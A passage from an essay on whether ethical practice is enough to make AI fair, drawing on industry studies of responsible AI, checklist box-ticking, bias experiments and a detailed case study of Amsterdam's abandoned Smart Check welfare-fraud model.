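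Other writers have tried to include the institutions from the start. Hayes, Fitzpatrick and Ferrández (2024), in *From applied ethics and ethical principles to virtue and narrative in AI practices*, defend an approach called virtuous practice design. It combines MacIntyre's virtues with the ethics of the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who described the ethical aim as a good life, with and for others, in just institutions. They argue for virtue partly because rules work badly when something unexpected happens. When engineers first built systems to recommend posts and news on social media, matching people with things that interested them did not seem to break any rule, but polarisation and misinformation followed.

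A wise engineer might not have foreseen those effects any better, though she might have reacted to them sooner. Hayes and colleagues keep principles as parts of the approach, but allow good judgement to override them. They know of little experience with the approach in real AI projects.

### Who writes the programs now?

Burbidge was replying to R. J. Snell's essay *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024). Snell argued that reasoning cannot guide people's use of AI unless they begin with a substantial account of what is good for human beings. Burbidge answers that such a complete account is unnecessary, because AI is a simple and limited tool for finding patterns and responding to them, and because humans write the programs.

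The description of AI as simple and limited looks much less plausible after 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a project in which the company's AI agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the stronger model's best possible performance in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent and designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the results. One may still call this pattern-finding, but then we can't infer much about the tool's limits from that label.

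The claim about who writes the programs has not held up either. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, and that engineers approved the code.

Companies that build AI are probably ahead of everyone else in using it to write code. A study in *Science*, reported by Fortune (2026), found that AI wrote about 29 per cent of the American Python functions (small units of program) it examined on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

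Burbidge's conclusion that people remain responsible for AI holds despite these figures, since people still set the goals and approve the results. His hope that programmers will find the ethics of AI in the act of programming is harder to defend. Much of a system's ethics depends on small technical choices, such as using "stayed two years" as the measure of a "good employee". If an AI agent makes that choice in the middle of a long task, a programmer may see it only as one of thousands of lines she has to review. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and the company expects human review to become a bottleneck if reviewers cannot keep up.

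Delegating work to AI agents also makes unwritten standards harder to rely on. A new colleague can learn a team's sense of fairness over months of working together. An AI agent may pick up some of it from the existing code, but a team that wants to be sure has to tell the agent what it wants, which means starting to state its principles.

### Six questions, and the case of Recall

In 2025, the philosophers Brian Ball and Alice Helliwell, of Northeastern University London, published a method that developers can use without training in moral theory. They call it the 3D model, after the stages of design, development and deployment. A blank template, *The 3D Model of Ethical AI Practice*, gives two main questions for each stage, with follow-up questions and space for answers.

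Their running example is Recall, a Windows 11 feature that Microsoft designed to help people find things they had seen on their computers, such as an email from the week before. Recall took a picture of the screen every few seconds, extracted the information and stored it in an unencrypted database. Security researchers showed that an intruder could get at everything in the database, including passwords and financial details. Microsoft withdrew the feature in June 2024.

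At the design stage, developers ask *what* they are building and *whether* to build it. The follow-up questions cover the system's aim, its benefits and who gets them, and its risks and who bears them. Ball and Helliwell fill in this part of the template for Recall. The benefit is convenience and the risk is that the wrong people will retrieve private information, so the developers should build the system only if they can secure it.

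At the development stage, developers ask *how* to build the system and *why* to build it that way. They consider how to collect training data without bias and how to protect privacy when storing data. Ball and Helliwell think a team that asked these questions about Recall would probably have considered encryption.

At deployment, developers have to ask *where* people can ethically use the system and *who* it will affect. They have to think about misuse as well as intended use, and about people other than the customer. For Recall, they would have had to imagine a thief or a blackmailer with access to months of screenshots from somebody's computer.

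The team reviews its earlier answers at every stage and passes on its recommendations. If Microsoft had recorded a decision to proceed only with robust security, and then launched Recall without it, nobody involved could have claimed not to have thought of the danger. The record could also protect a junior developer whose managers ignored her warning. Ball and Helliwell add that developers should investigate when they don't know an answer, rather than just write down their best guess.

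These are sensible questions, but Ball and Helliwell wrote their answers after security researchers had found the problem with Recall, so the example may make the questions look more powerful than they are. A team at Microsoft could have answered the question about risks by writing that the pictures would never leave the user's computer, as Microsoft stressed when it announced Recall. Because this was a real safeguard against some dangers, a conscientious team might have stopped there. Outsiders do not know which questions Microsoft's developers asked, so they cannot tell whether the developers failed to ask about security or asked and gave a poor answer.

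### Would answering the questions be enough?

Ball and Helliwell write that properly addressing the main questions "should suffice for ethical AI development", and that doing so is certainly necessary.

If "properly" means that the system turns out well, the claim is true by definition. If it means that the team asked every question, investigated what it did not know and recorded its reasoning, the claim is informative but doubtful. A team could do all of this for the hiring system and still sincerely conclude that a three-in-ten error rate for capable women is acceptable because the system saves recruiters time.

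The claim that the six questions are necessary has a similar problem. Teams use other methods to think about ethics, and some of those teams presumably build good systems without these questions. Ball and Helliwell could reply that any such team must have settled the same matters in some other form. That is probably right, but almost every software project, good or bad, settles what to build, how to build it and where to use it.

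They intend the model for implementation and do not claim that it operationalises principles. They rely on a distinction, from the debate about Wittgenstein, between conforming to a rule and taking guidance from it. A driver stuck in traffic conforms to the speed limit even if she has never noticed the signs. A more useful example is that most people speak their first language grammatically without being able to state its grammar. Developers might likewise learn to build systems that conform to the principles of AI ethics without having those principles in mind.

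The comparison with grammar, though attractive, is the weakest part of the idea. Children learn to speak correctly because listeners react at once to their mistakes, and because correct English is roughly whatever competent speakers accept. The hiring team gets no such correction, because the applicants it wrongs are not in the room and may never find out. The team also cannot make the ranking fair by agreeing that it is.

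Ball and Helliwell concede that the model can work only if companies have policies and structures that support it, and they agree with Munn that governments need to regulate and enforce. These conditions are consistent with their claim that ethical practice is enough if they merely get people to answer the questions honestly. But in their account, senior managers responsible for ethics also use fundamental principles to set the organisation's positions. Developers can then work without moral theory because those managers have already applied it.

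Ball and Helliwell describe their model as a supplement to principles. They also ask how developers could choose the right technical tool without interpreting a principle to guide the choice, which is a good question for anyone who thinks practice needs no principles.

Only testing can show whether the 3D model improves anything, and Ball and Helliwell say that nobody had tested it when they published it. They expected that tests might lead them to change the follow-up questions. No test seems to have appeared since. The nearest thing to one is a trial of a different method, the Data Ethics Emergency Drill, in which data science teams work through an invented ethical scenario about their own kind of work. *This is a Drill* (2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Bristol, developed the drill and evaluated it with three industry teams over five rounds. The trial shows that researchers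 can take such methods into companies, but it was a small trial of a role-play exercise and is not evidence for the 3D model's questions.

### How would a team recognise a good answer?

Suppose two teams building the same hiring system ask whether it disproportionately burdens some people. One team says no, because the software applies the same standard to everyone. The other says yes, because the software overlooks capable women three times as often as capable men. Both answer in good faith. Deciding between them requires a view about what applicants are owed, which the question doesn't provide.

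Snell makes a related point about philosophy in general. Socrates questioned people about justice until their definitions failed, and at the end of the first book of Plato's *Republic* he admits that he still doesn't know what justice is. Snell compares neutral reasoning to an umpire who understands the physics of a moving ball but not the purpose of the game. Snell's remedy is the tradition of Aristotle, which he admits not everyone finds persuasive. A software company is unlikely to get its staff to agree on a full theory of human life, but it might get them to agree that the system should not overlook capable people because of their sex.

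People can also judge answers by comparing them with past cases. The American commission that wrote the Belmont Report on medical research included people of very different moral and religious views. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked for the commission, reported that its members often agreed about what to do in particular cases but disagreed about why. This is probably the best evidence that a group can practise ethics well without first agreeing on principles. But the commissioners had a long record of research cases to compare, and they still wrote down principles so that people who had not been at the meetings could use what the commission had learned.

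A team could also ask the people its system affects, as the 3D model recommends. Applicants would notice things that developers miss. But someone who took unpaid internships and someone who could not afford to would disagree about whether internships should count. The team would still have to decide whose objection was better.

Even ethicists who avoid the usual lists of principles end up with some other standard. Ratti describes approaches he calls principle-free. In one, ethicists ask whether AI gives some people power over others. In another, they ask whether it widens what people are really able to do and be. Both questions tell a team what to look for, and both could easily be stated as principles.

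The 3D model's questions also contain principles. Developers ask whether a system would do good and avoid harm, whether it benefits some people at others' expense, and how to respect autonomy, avoid bias and protect privacy. These are stated principles even though they are phrased as questions, and the choice of which ones to include matters. No question in the template directly covers whether the people a system affects will be able to find out how it reached a decision about them. A careful team might raise this under the last question, about those people's legitimate interests. But the hiring team could fill in every box without discussing what to tell the woman it rejected, whereas a team that had committed in writing to transparency would have a reason to notice the missing question.

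## What do organisations achieve when they try?

Nobody has tested the 3D model, but companies have tried other kinds of responsible AI for years, and researchers have talked to many of the people doing the work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 of the resulting studies.

The reviewers searched databases in computing and other fields, followed up citations until they found nothing new, and read all the papers themselves. The earliest paper dates from 2019 and the search ended in August 2025. Every study had to involve people who work on AI in industry, so the review leaves out studies of public bodies alone. It also leaves out papers whose authors tested an algorithm without involving anyone who might use it. Only nine of the studies included anybody from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and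 all nine had previously published studies that qualified for the review, so they know the field well but are not outsiders.

### More people and more tests

In studies from 2019 to 2022, researchers often met developers who had never thought of fairness or explanation as part of their job. Some believed their work raised no such issues. In later studies, even people without an ethics role could usually say why fairness and explanation mattered. Most of this evidence comes from comparing different groups of volunteers several years apart, but one researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

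The work also changed. In the early studies, fairness testing depended on individual enthusiasts. Developers came across biases by chance, or started checking for them after a casual chat at work. From 2023 on, researchers met people with "responsible AI" in their job titles and teams with in-house procedures for fairness testing. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Developers also use free software toolkits, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn, that calculate fairness metrics. Many people in the earlier studies had never heard of these toolkits.

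In 2019 the hiring team might have compared its error rates for men and women only if somebody happened to think of it. A large company may now employ someone to make that comparison before every launch. That's an improvement, because the check no longer depends on one enthusiast.

Still, it doesn't take much to count as practising responsible AI. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) studied product managers, who decide what a piece of software should do. About 80 per cent of those surveyed reported at least one responsible AI practice. The most common were considering and protecting people's privacy (47 per cent), taking a training course (43 per cent) and asking about the limitations of data or models (38 per cent). A manager who had only taken a course would be counted in the 80 per cent.

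### What gets in the way

More than 120 of the 161 papers in the review report that people lack the expertise or training to do the work well. Some developers tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data. If the hiring team did this, its software could still mark women down for career gaps, and the team would find it harder to measure how many capable women the software was rejecting. Other developers ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. In another study, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and found reasons to accept suspicious behaviour by a model. In cases like these, a tool can make people more confident in a bad system.

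A similar number of papers, more than 120, report that companies put other AI work first. Staff have to fit fairness checks into schedules that product teams set, and some said they could do only superficial checks although they knew how to do more thorough ones. Start-ups have the least time to spare. Managers resist the work when it would cost money or delay a launch. MacIntyre would have seen this as an institution's pursuit of money corrupting the practice it houses. The most effective arguments for more support appeal to profit, customers' demands or regulation, but several studies warn that a company persuaded by profit may do only as much as it needs to protect its reputation.

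Over 100 papers say that guidelines and tools don't fit the work. Most toolkits examine a finished model's output, and few help with earlier choices, such as which problem to solve or how to label the data. A toolkit could show the hiring team that its ranking overlooks capable women, but it would not prompt anyone to ask whether "stayed two years" was a good measure of a good employee. Responsibility may also be split between companies. The employer may hold the personal data needed for a bias test, while only the vendor knows how the model works.

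The same thing can happen inside one company. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from Stanford and the luxury-goods group LVMH, assessed a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units. Head office had issued a charter promising explainability, fairness and privacy, and had left each unit to work out how to comply. In 2024 it was still developing a way to check compliance. The researchers found that units interpreted the guidance differently and that accountability for risk was inconsistent. The company helped to write the study and chose which systems to assess, so the findings are unlikely to be too harsh.

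### Filling in the form

Some people in the reviewed studies feared that their work was turning into box-ticking. Deng and colleagues compare this with the legal scholar Lauren Edelman's finding that American companies responded to anti-discrimination law by setting up personnel procedures. Courts accepted these procedures as evidence of good faith, even where the treatment of employees had not changed. The reviewers suspect that something similar may be starting in responsible AI.

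Completed forms are better evidence than interviews of how carefully people fill them in, because people may not admit to carelessness or even notice it. Companies rarely publish their forms, but academic researchers have published theirs. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed the checklists for 3,214 papers accepted by a leading conference on language technology in 2025. Each checklist has 23 questions on topics such as risks, privacy and the treatment of human participants. Authors who answer "no" to a detailed question are often supposed to explain why.

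In the main part of the conference, Jinnath and Zhao found that 45 per cent of these explanations were blank or no more than ten words long, and that 53 per cent of authors dismissed a question about whether they had discussed the potential risks of their work. About 6 per cent of checklists contained contradictions. For example, an author might say that a study had no human participants and then describe how participants were paid. Some authors who said they had discussed risks pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations.

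Counting words is a crude way to judge an explanation. "We used no personal data" is a good answer in five words, and some papers on grammar probably pose little risk. The authors were also academics with a conference deadline rather than companies with a product to sell. But the contradictions are harder to excuse, and the authors apparently knew that anyone could read their answers. People filling in an internal company form, which outsiders never see, have even less reason to be careful.

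### Do the tools work?

Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 people per study. Surveys were used in 28 and workshops in 26, and some studies combined methods. Only three reported observing and questioning people as they worked, and two ran controlled experiments. The evidence is therefore mostly about what people say they do. A manager may truthfully tell an interviewer that her company now tests every model for bias, but the interviewer still doesn't know whether the tests find any, whether anyone fixes it, or whether applicants get a fairer ranking as a result.

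This is partly because the reviewers left out purely technical tests of algorithms. But including them would not have helped much, because showing that a method reduces bias on a researcher's computer doesn't show what happens when a busy company adopts it. Most of the studies also looked at older systems that make predictions, as the hiring software does. It is unclear how far the findings apply to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where Deng and colleagues call for research.

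Few evaluations of responsible AI tools examine whether the tools achieve their intended effect. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that discussed evaluations of 27 tools, including software toolkits, documentation templates and workshop guides. It distinguishes a tool's usability, or how easily people can use it, from its effectiveness, or whether using it causes the intended change in a particular setting. Most evaluations were about usability. Only four publications directly discussed claims about effectiveness, and those claims were modest. One was about how a workshop guide performed in a classroom.

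Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools for variety from a list of 145, so the sample doesn't give reliable percentages for the whole field. Their description of the typical test is more informative. One person tries the tool alone on a public dataset, such as American census records from 1994. The tool would pass this test even if the same person, working in a company, used it easily and found a problem but couldn't persuade her manager to spend a month fixing it.

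They also question the common assumption that a good tool should fit into the way people already work. Many of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review recommend this, because busy developers ignore tools that slow them down. But the tools exist because the usual ways of working produce unfair systems. A fairness check that takes the hiring team thirty seconds is more likely to become routine, but that may be because it never makes anyone stop and think. Developers probably need convenient tools for routine measurements, but tools for questions such as what should count as a good employee may work because they are somewhat inconvenient.

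### An experiment that measured bias

One older experiment did measure what happened to the systems. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 engineers to write algorithms that predicted people's maths test scores from the kind of information found in a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a university machine learning course, where the task was a graded assignment, and the rest were freelancers.

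The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. The first got training data from a skewed selection of people. This is a normal problem in hiring, since a company knows how well its employees perform but not how the applicants it rejected would have performed. The second group got data without this problem. The third got the skewed data and a simple reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth got the skewed data, the reminder, and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for the skew.

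The researchers then compared the algorithms' predictions with the real scores of 20,000 people. They also gave the algorithms pairs of imaginary applicants who were identical except for their gender, to see whether the predictions changed.

Most of the bias came from the data. Engineers with better data produced less biased predictions, and about a third of the benefit came from extra effort. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those given it didn't follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code.

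According to Deng and colleagues, awareness is what has most clearly improved in industry, but in this experiment making people aware of bias did little to reduce it. The result for the technical paper fits the many reports that developers lack the training to use the tools they have. However, a reminder on a homework assignment is much weaker than a permanent fairness team, and Cowgill and colleagues warn that their results may not apply in other settings. Getting better data could also be expensive for a company, because the hiring team might have to employ some people whom its software ranked low to find out how they performed.

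### Where good intentions get lost

Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed anti-trafficking workers from law enforcement, companies, research and organisations that support survivors. Many of the workers' ethical concerns never made it into the systems they built. A company might fail in this way because it never cared very much, but that is harder to believe of people who work against trafficking.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe four moments in dealing with a concern. In perception, someone notices a problem. In judgement, people decide how much it matters compared with other things. In action, they try to do something about it, if they have the time and authority. In materialisation, the concern becomes part of the system or of the rules for using it.

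One interviewee, identified as B, worked on a team developing a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation. The team realised that its members were experts on technology but not on workers' lives, so they went to meet users (perception). Frontline staff wanted the tool to collect photographs because many workers had similar names, but the team decided that photographs would put workers in too much danger (judgement). The team had time for fieldwork and revisions, which B attributed to working at a research institute (action). The tool collects no photographs, restricts access to voice recordings and asks workers whether they want help to leave (materialisation). It survived a change of institution because a partner organisation took it over.

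Other concerns were not followed through. When the interviewer asked an investigator, A, whether some indicators might lead to racial profiling, A had nothing to add. E, who gathers intelligence on the dark web, was aware of privacy but reduced it to handling data securely and lawfully, and thought that protecting data at all costs would hinder the work. D wanted to spend time with the people who would use a tool for assessing the risk of forced labour at sea, but D's fellowship provided no money, contacts or authority for this. D lost motivation and never finished the prototype.

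Do-Ngoc and Carmel object to the phrase "principle-practice gap" because it suggests that the principle is finished and people only have to carry it out, and that those who fail need more training or closer supervision. Their cases support their objection to these remedies. Training might have helped A see the danger of profiling, but D already knew what to do and needed money.

The word "gap" can still be useful if it means a shortfall, whatever the cause, because some failures would be hard to describe without it. If a principle means whatever people come to understand by it in their work, then E fully respected privacy by keeping the data secure. But Do-Ngoc and Carmel say that E's concern was "narrowed", which makes sense only if privacy means more than E took it to mean.

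### Bad incentives or blind spots?

These studies suggest two explanations for why organisations fail. People may see the problem but have good reasons, such as money and promotion, to leave it alone. Or their institutions and professions may shape what they can see as a problem.

Most of the evidence from industry seems to point to incentives as the main obstacle to ethical practice. One study in the review was based on interviews with 40 AI developers from around the world in 2022. All but three were at least vaguely aware of the ethical debates in their field, and 27 had been unsure at some point in the previous five years of the right thing to do with a dataset or a model. The developers often brought up obstacles without being specifically asked, most commonly incentives that favoured profit and reputation. Four had known what was right but been unable to do it, and three of them had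 left their team or company. People who volunteer for an interview about ethics are probably more aware of it than most, but nothing suggests that these developers were indifferent.

The anti-trafficking interviews are better evidence of blind spots. N's organisation runs a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation. N assumes that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no user accounts, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a quick-exit button. N sees a digital trace as something that could get a person hurt, while E sees it as a lead. Neither has an obvious financial reason for their view, and a bonus for protecting privacy would not by itself have made E share N's worry.

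But incentives matter in the anti-trafficking field too. H, who works on software that rates companies' supply chains, said that revenue had to come first and that companies mostly acted under pressure from investors. Another interviewee pointed out that the real customer of a charity's project is the donor. Institutions also don't completely determine what people notice. K and E both worked with the police, but K worried about biased data and surveillance in a way that E did not, perhaps because K had an academic background. The interviews can't show how much each explanation contributes.

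With more time and money, D would have gone to meet the tool's users. A knew that many victims never appear in official records and proposed using more indicators to find them. With a bigger budget, A would probably have built a system with more indicators but the same risk of profiling.

The studies of industry probably also underestimate blind spots, because people can tell an interviewer about obstacles they ran into, such as being refused a bias test, but not about problems they never noticed. A developer who never wondered whether "stayed two years" was unfair to people caring for relatives would not mention it. A's difficulty with profiling emerged only because the interviewer raised the subject. When the 40 developers described where they had gone or would go for help with an ethical problem, 15 named colleagues, only one named the community that the system affected, and none named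 a code of ethics. Colleagues with the same training and job will often have missed the same problems.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Cowgill and colleagues also varied the engineers' incentives, which had more effect when the engineers had good data. Rewards may therefore achieve little where people have distorted information. If the hiring company doubled its ethics budget, its staff would probably test more thoroughly for the differences they already knew about. To find other differences, they would have to talk to some of the people the software rejected.

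## What happened when a city followed the recommended steps?

Amsterdam talked to the people its software would assess. Between 2019 and 2023, the city's welfare department developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and tried to follow the usual advice on responsible AI throughout. It also let outsiders examine the work, so they know far more about Smart Check than about most such systems. Lighthouse Reports, which investigated the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, writes in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that Amsterdam followed "every piece of advice" and that the system still failed. Smart Check is probably the closest thing to a test of whether following ethical practice in full makes AI transparent, fair and equal.

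The city had reason to be careful. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the national government used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

### The steps

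When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In those cases, the city may have "wrongly harassed people", said Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial check, send fewer people to the investigators and find a larger share of applications with real errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also hoped to keep people out of debt, because anyone who is overpaid has to return the money.

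The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that scores each characteristic more or less separately and adds up the scores, so staff can see what raised or lowered the total. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Staff still made the decisions. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the government's public entry on Smart Check, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it and a third decided on the benefit.

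The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, from which it learned what distinguished the cases with problems. Sennay Ghebreab, a University of Amsterdam researcher whose lab the city consulted, saw a risk that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model would wrongly learn that the group commits more fraud. The records were also unrepresentative. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' technical account, notes that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7 per cent of people on benefits.

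The city then sought outside opinions. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Staff assessed its effects on privacy and human rights, and by May 2022 they could also consult the City of Amsterdam's guidance on bias, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022).

In late 2021 the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who advised the city on welfare. After two more meetings the members still opposed it. They persuaded the team to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. In March 2022 they told the city to stop, but it carried on.

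The team also tested the caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, sending them to investigators who found no good reason for the referral. Without this test, the city could not have known whether a biased model was better or worse than the people it would replace.

Finally, the city made the model public. It entered Smart Check in the Algorithm Register before the pilot, and when Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, it handed them over immediately. In other investigations, the journalists had fought for more than a year to get such material. However, the latest version of the register entry, from September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still repeats a claim from before the pilot that it is fairer and more accurate than staff. Gemeente.nu's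 *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) describes other registrations as incomplete and the government's guidance on algorithms as often unknown and too complex.

### Correcting the first model

In 2022 the team ran the first model on eleven months of recent applications. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. These figures count wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in their group, which is one of several ways to measure fairness. The model was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

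The model therefore still treated nationalities differently even though nationality had been left out, presumably because some of the 15 characteristics were related to it. The team knew the project would end unless it could correct this, so it tried reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training.

Suppose the records contain 100 investigations of people with a Western nationality, 40 of which found a problem, and 100 of people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of which did. A model trained on them may treat anything common among the non-Western applicants as a warning sign. To prevent this, the team can count each Western case with a problem as 1.25 cases and each non-Western case with a problem as about 0.83, so that both groups have 50. For the 60 Western and 40 non-Western cases without a problem, the team reverses the weights, which again gives 50 in each group.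 Nationality then no longer predicts the outcome in the training data, and characteristics that stand in for nationality lose much of their influence. These numbers are invented, but the city raised and lowered its weights in this pattern.

Reweighting does not show why the groups differed. The arithmetic would be the same whether the 60 non-Western cases reflected prejudiced investigators, more mistakes on the forms, or both.

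In tests, reweighting made Western and non-Western applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and the model seemed 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, took the near-equal rates as permission to continue. But the team had corrected only for nationality. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the journalists found that reweighting had widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked for differences between people with and without children.

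Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials that equal averages could hide unfairness to smaller groups. A model could treat migrants fairly overall and still treat migrant women badly, or only those in certain neighbourhoods.

### The pilot

For several months in 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias came back, but in the opposite direction. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

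| Who did the screening | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch nationals, by about 30 per cent | Men, by 14 per cent |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch nationals | Women, by 22 per cent |

The journalists also found that the model led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and that it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with something wrong.

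The extra investigations probably happened because the model gave ordinary applicants risk scores that were too high. It was trained on records in which more than half the cases had problems, and every application scoring above 0.56 went to the investigators. Raising the cut-off would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22 per cent gap would mean it had wrongly flagged about 98 of the women, and a difference of 18 people could well be luck.

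The City of Amsterdam describes the pilot more favorably in its project overview. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer people wrongly flagged. But it also reports that the bias analysis was inconclusive, so even by the city's account, officials could not establish that the model was not discriminating. The journalists' account deserves more weight because it is more detailed and relies on figures the city itself supplied.

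De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to test and improve it. In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to stop. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman (a member of the city's executive) responsible for social affairs, ended the work. City councillors agreed with him the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

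### Did the practice fail?

De Zwart told the journalists that the city had used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" and had still gone ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. If he is right that the city used them all, Smart Check is a counterexample to the claim that fully carrying out good practice makes a system fair.

A defender of the claim can answer that the city left things out. The pilot's failure alone doesn't prove that, but the team could have spotted two of the problems beforehand. It had records showing that the training cases were very different from ordinary applicants, so it had reason to check the cut-off before using it on real people. It also had reason to test for bias against parents, because Amsterdam had once used a scorecard that treated parenthood as a risk factor for fraud.

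Amsterdam's practice was therefore very good but not complete. But a higher cut-off and a test for parents would not obviously have kept the model from becoming biased against women and Dutch nationals. The reweighted model had passed the team's test for bias by nationality. The case counts against the idea that ethical practice is enough, mainly because the city lacked so many of the usual excuses. It had money, expert advice and a strong wish to avoid another scandal.

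### Was stopping a success?

Another reading is that the practice worked, because it led the city to abandon an unfair system. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency CNAF said it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam measured bias in Smart Check during a pilot and dropped the system before it became routine. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, thinks any solution will take trial and error and that "you have to pay that cost".

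This is a fair defence of testing, but the tests alone did not stop the project. The people who ran it looked at the results and asked for more time. Groot Wassink later said it would have been very difficult for him to justify a pilot with such a biased algorithm, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. A manager at the hiring company could receive the same test results without facing criticism from opposing parties.

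Stopping Smart Check did not make the treatment of applicants fair either, because the city went back to caseworkers, whom its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Chen said nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. By the time the journalists published their story in June 2025, Amsterdam had several times postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process.

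Groot Wassink wrote in a 2024 draft letter to councillors, the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, that the city could not prevent bias because every human being has it. But he said it would try adding random checks to the ones staff made on suspicion. This is a sensible idea, because random checks would show whether staff suspect the right people. They would also have given Smart Check less skewed data to learn from.

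*Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that an internal analysis at the national benefits agency UWV found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. In Amsterdam, the caseworkers' errors had shown the opposite bias, so a city cannot assume it knows whom its staff disadvantage.

### Was the Participation Council right?

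The Participation Council had objected before anyone had test results. Its members thought it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as age as signs of fraud. They also complained that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. Their most far-reaching objection was that it was "disproportionate" to process everyone's personal data to find the roughly 3 per cent of applications that were fraudulent.

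The city removed age and published a lot about the model, which partly addressed the first two complaints. It could also reply that caseworkers already read every application, and that it was looking for honest mistakes as well as fraud. But the model compared applicants with thousands of earlier suspects, which a caseworker reading a form does not do. This extra intrusion needed a benefit to justify it, and judging by the journalists' figures, there seems to have been hardly any.

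*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) discusses how a Dutch court weighed a similar question in 2020, when it ruled on SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. The court found that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between catching fraud and respecting privacy. The ruling shows that a system can be unacceptable for reasons that a bias test would never detect. It does not settle whether Smart Check was acceptable, because the state had kept SyRI's workings secret, while Amsterdam disclosed much of its model.

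Opposition to such systems has hardened since. In June 2026, Amnesty International's *Global* (2026) called for a ban on risk profiling in social security, law enforcement and migration, arguing that it is incompatible with human rights law. Van Trigt's *Amnesty International* (2026), a Dutch public administration magazine's report on the proposal, adds that there is strikingly little evidence that these algorithms work. Bodaar had already ruled out another attempt in Amsterdam in 2025, saying "Niente, zero, nada" about using AI to assess welfare applicants.

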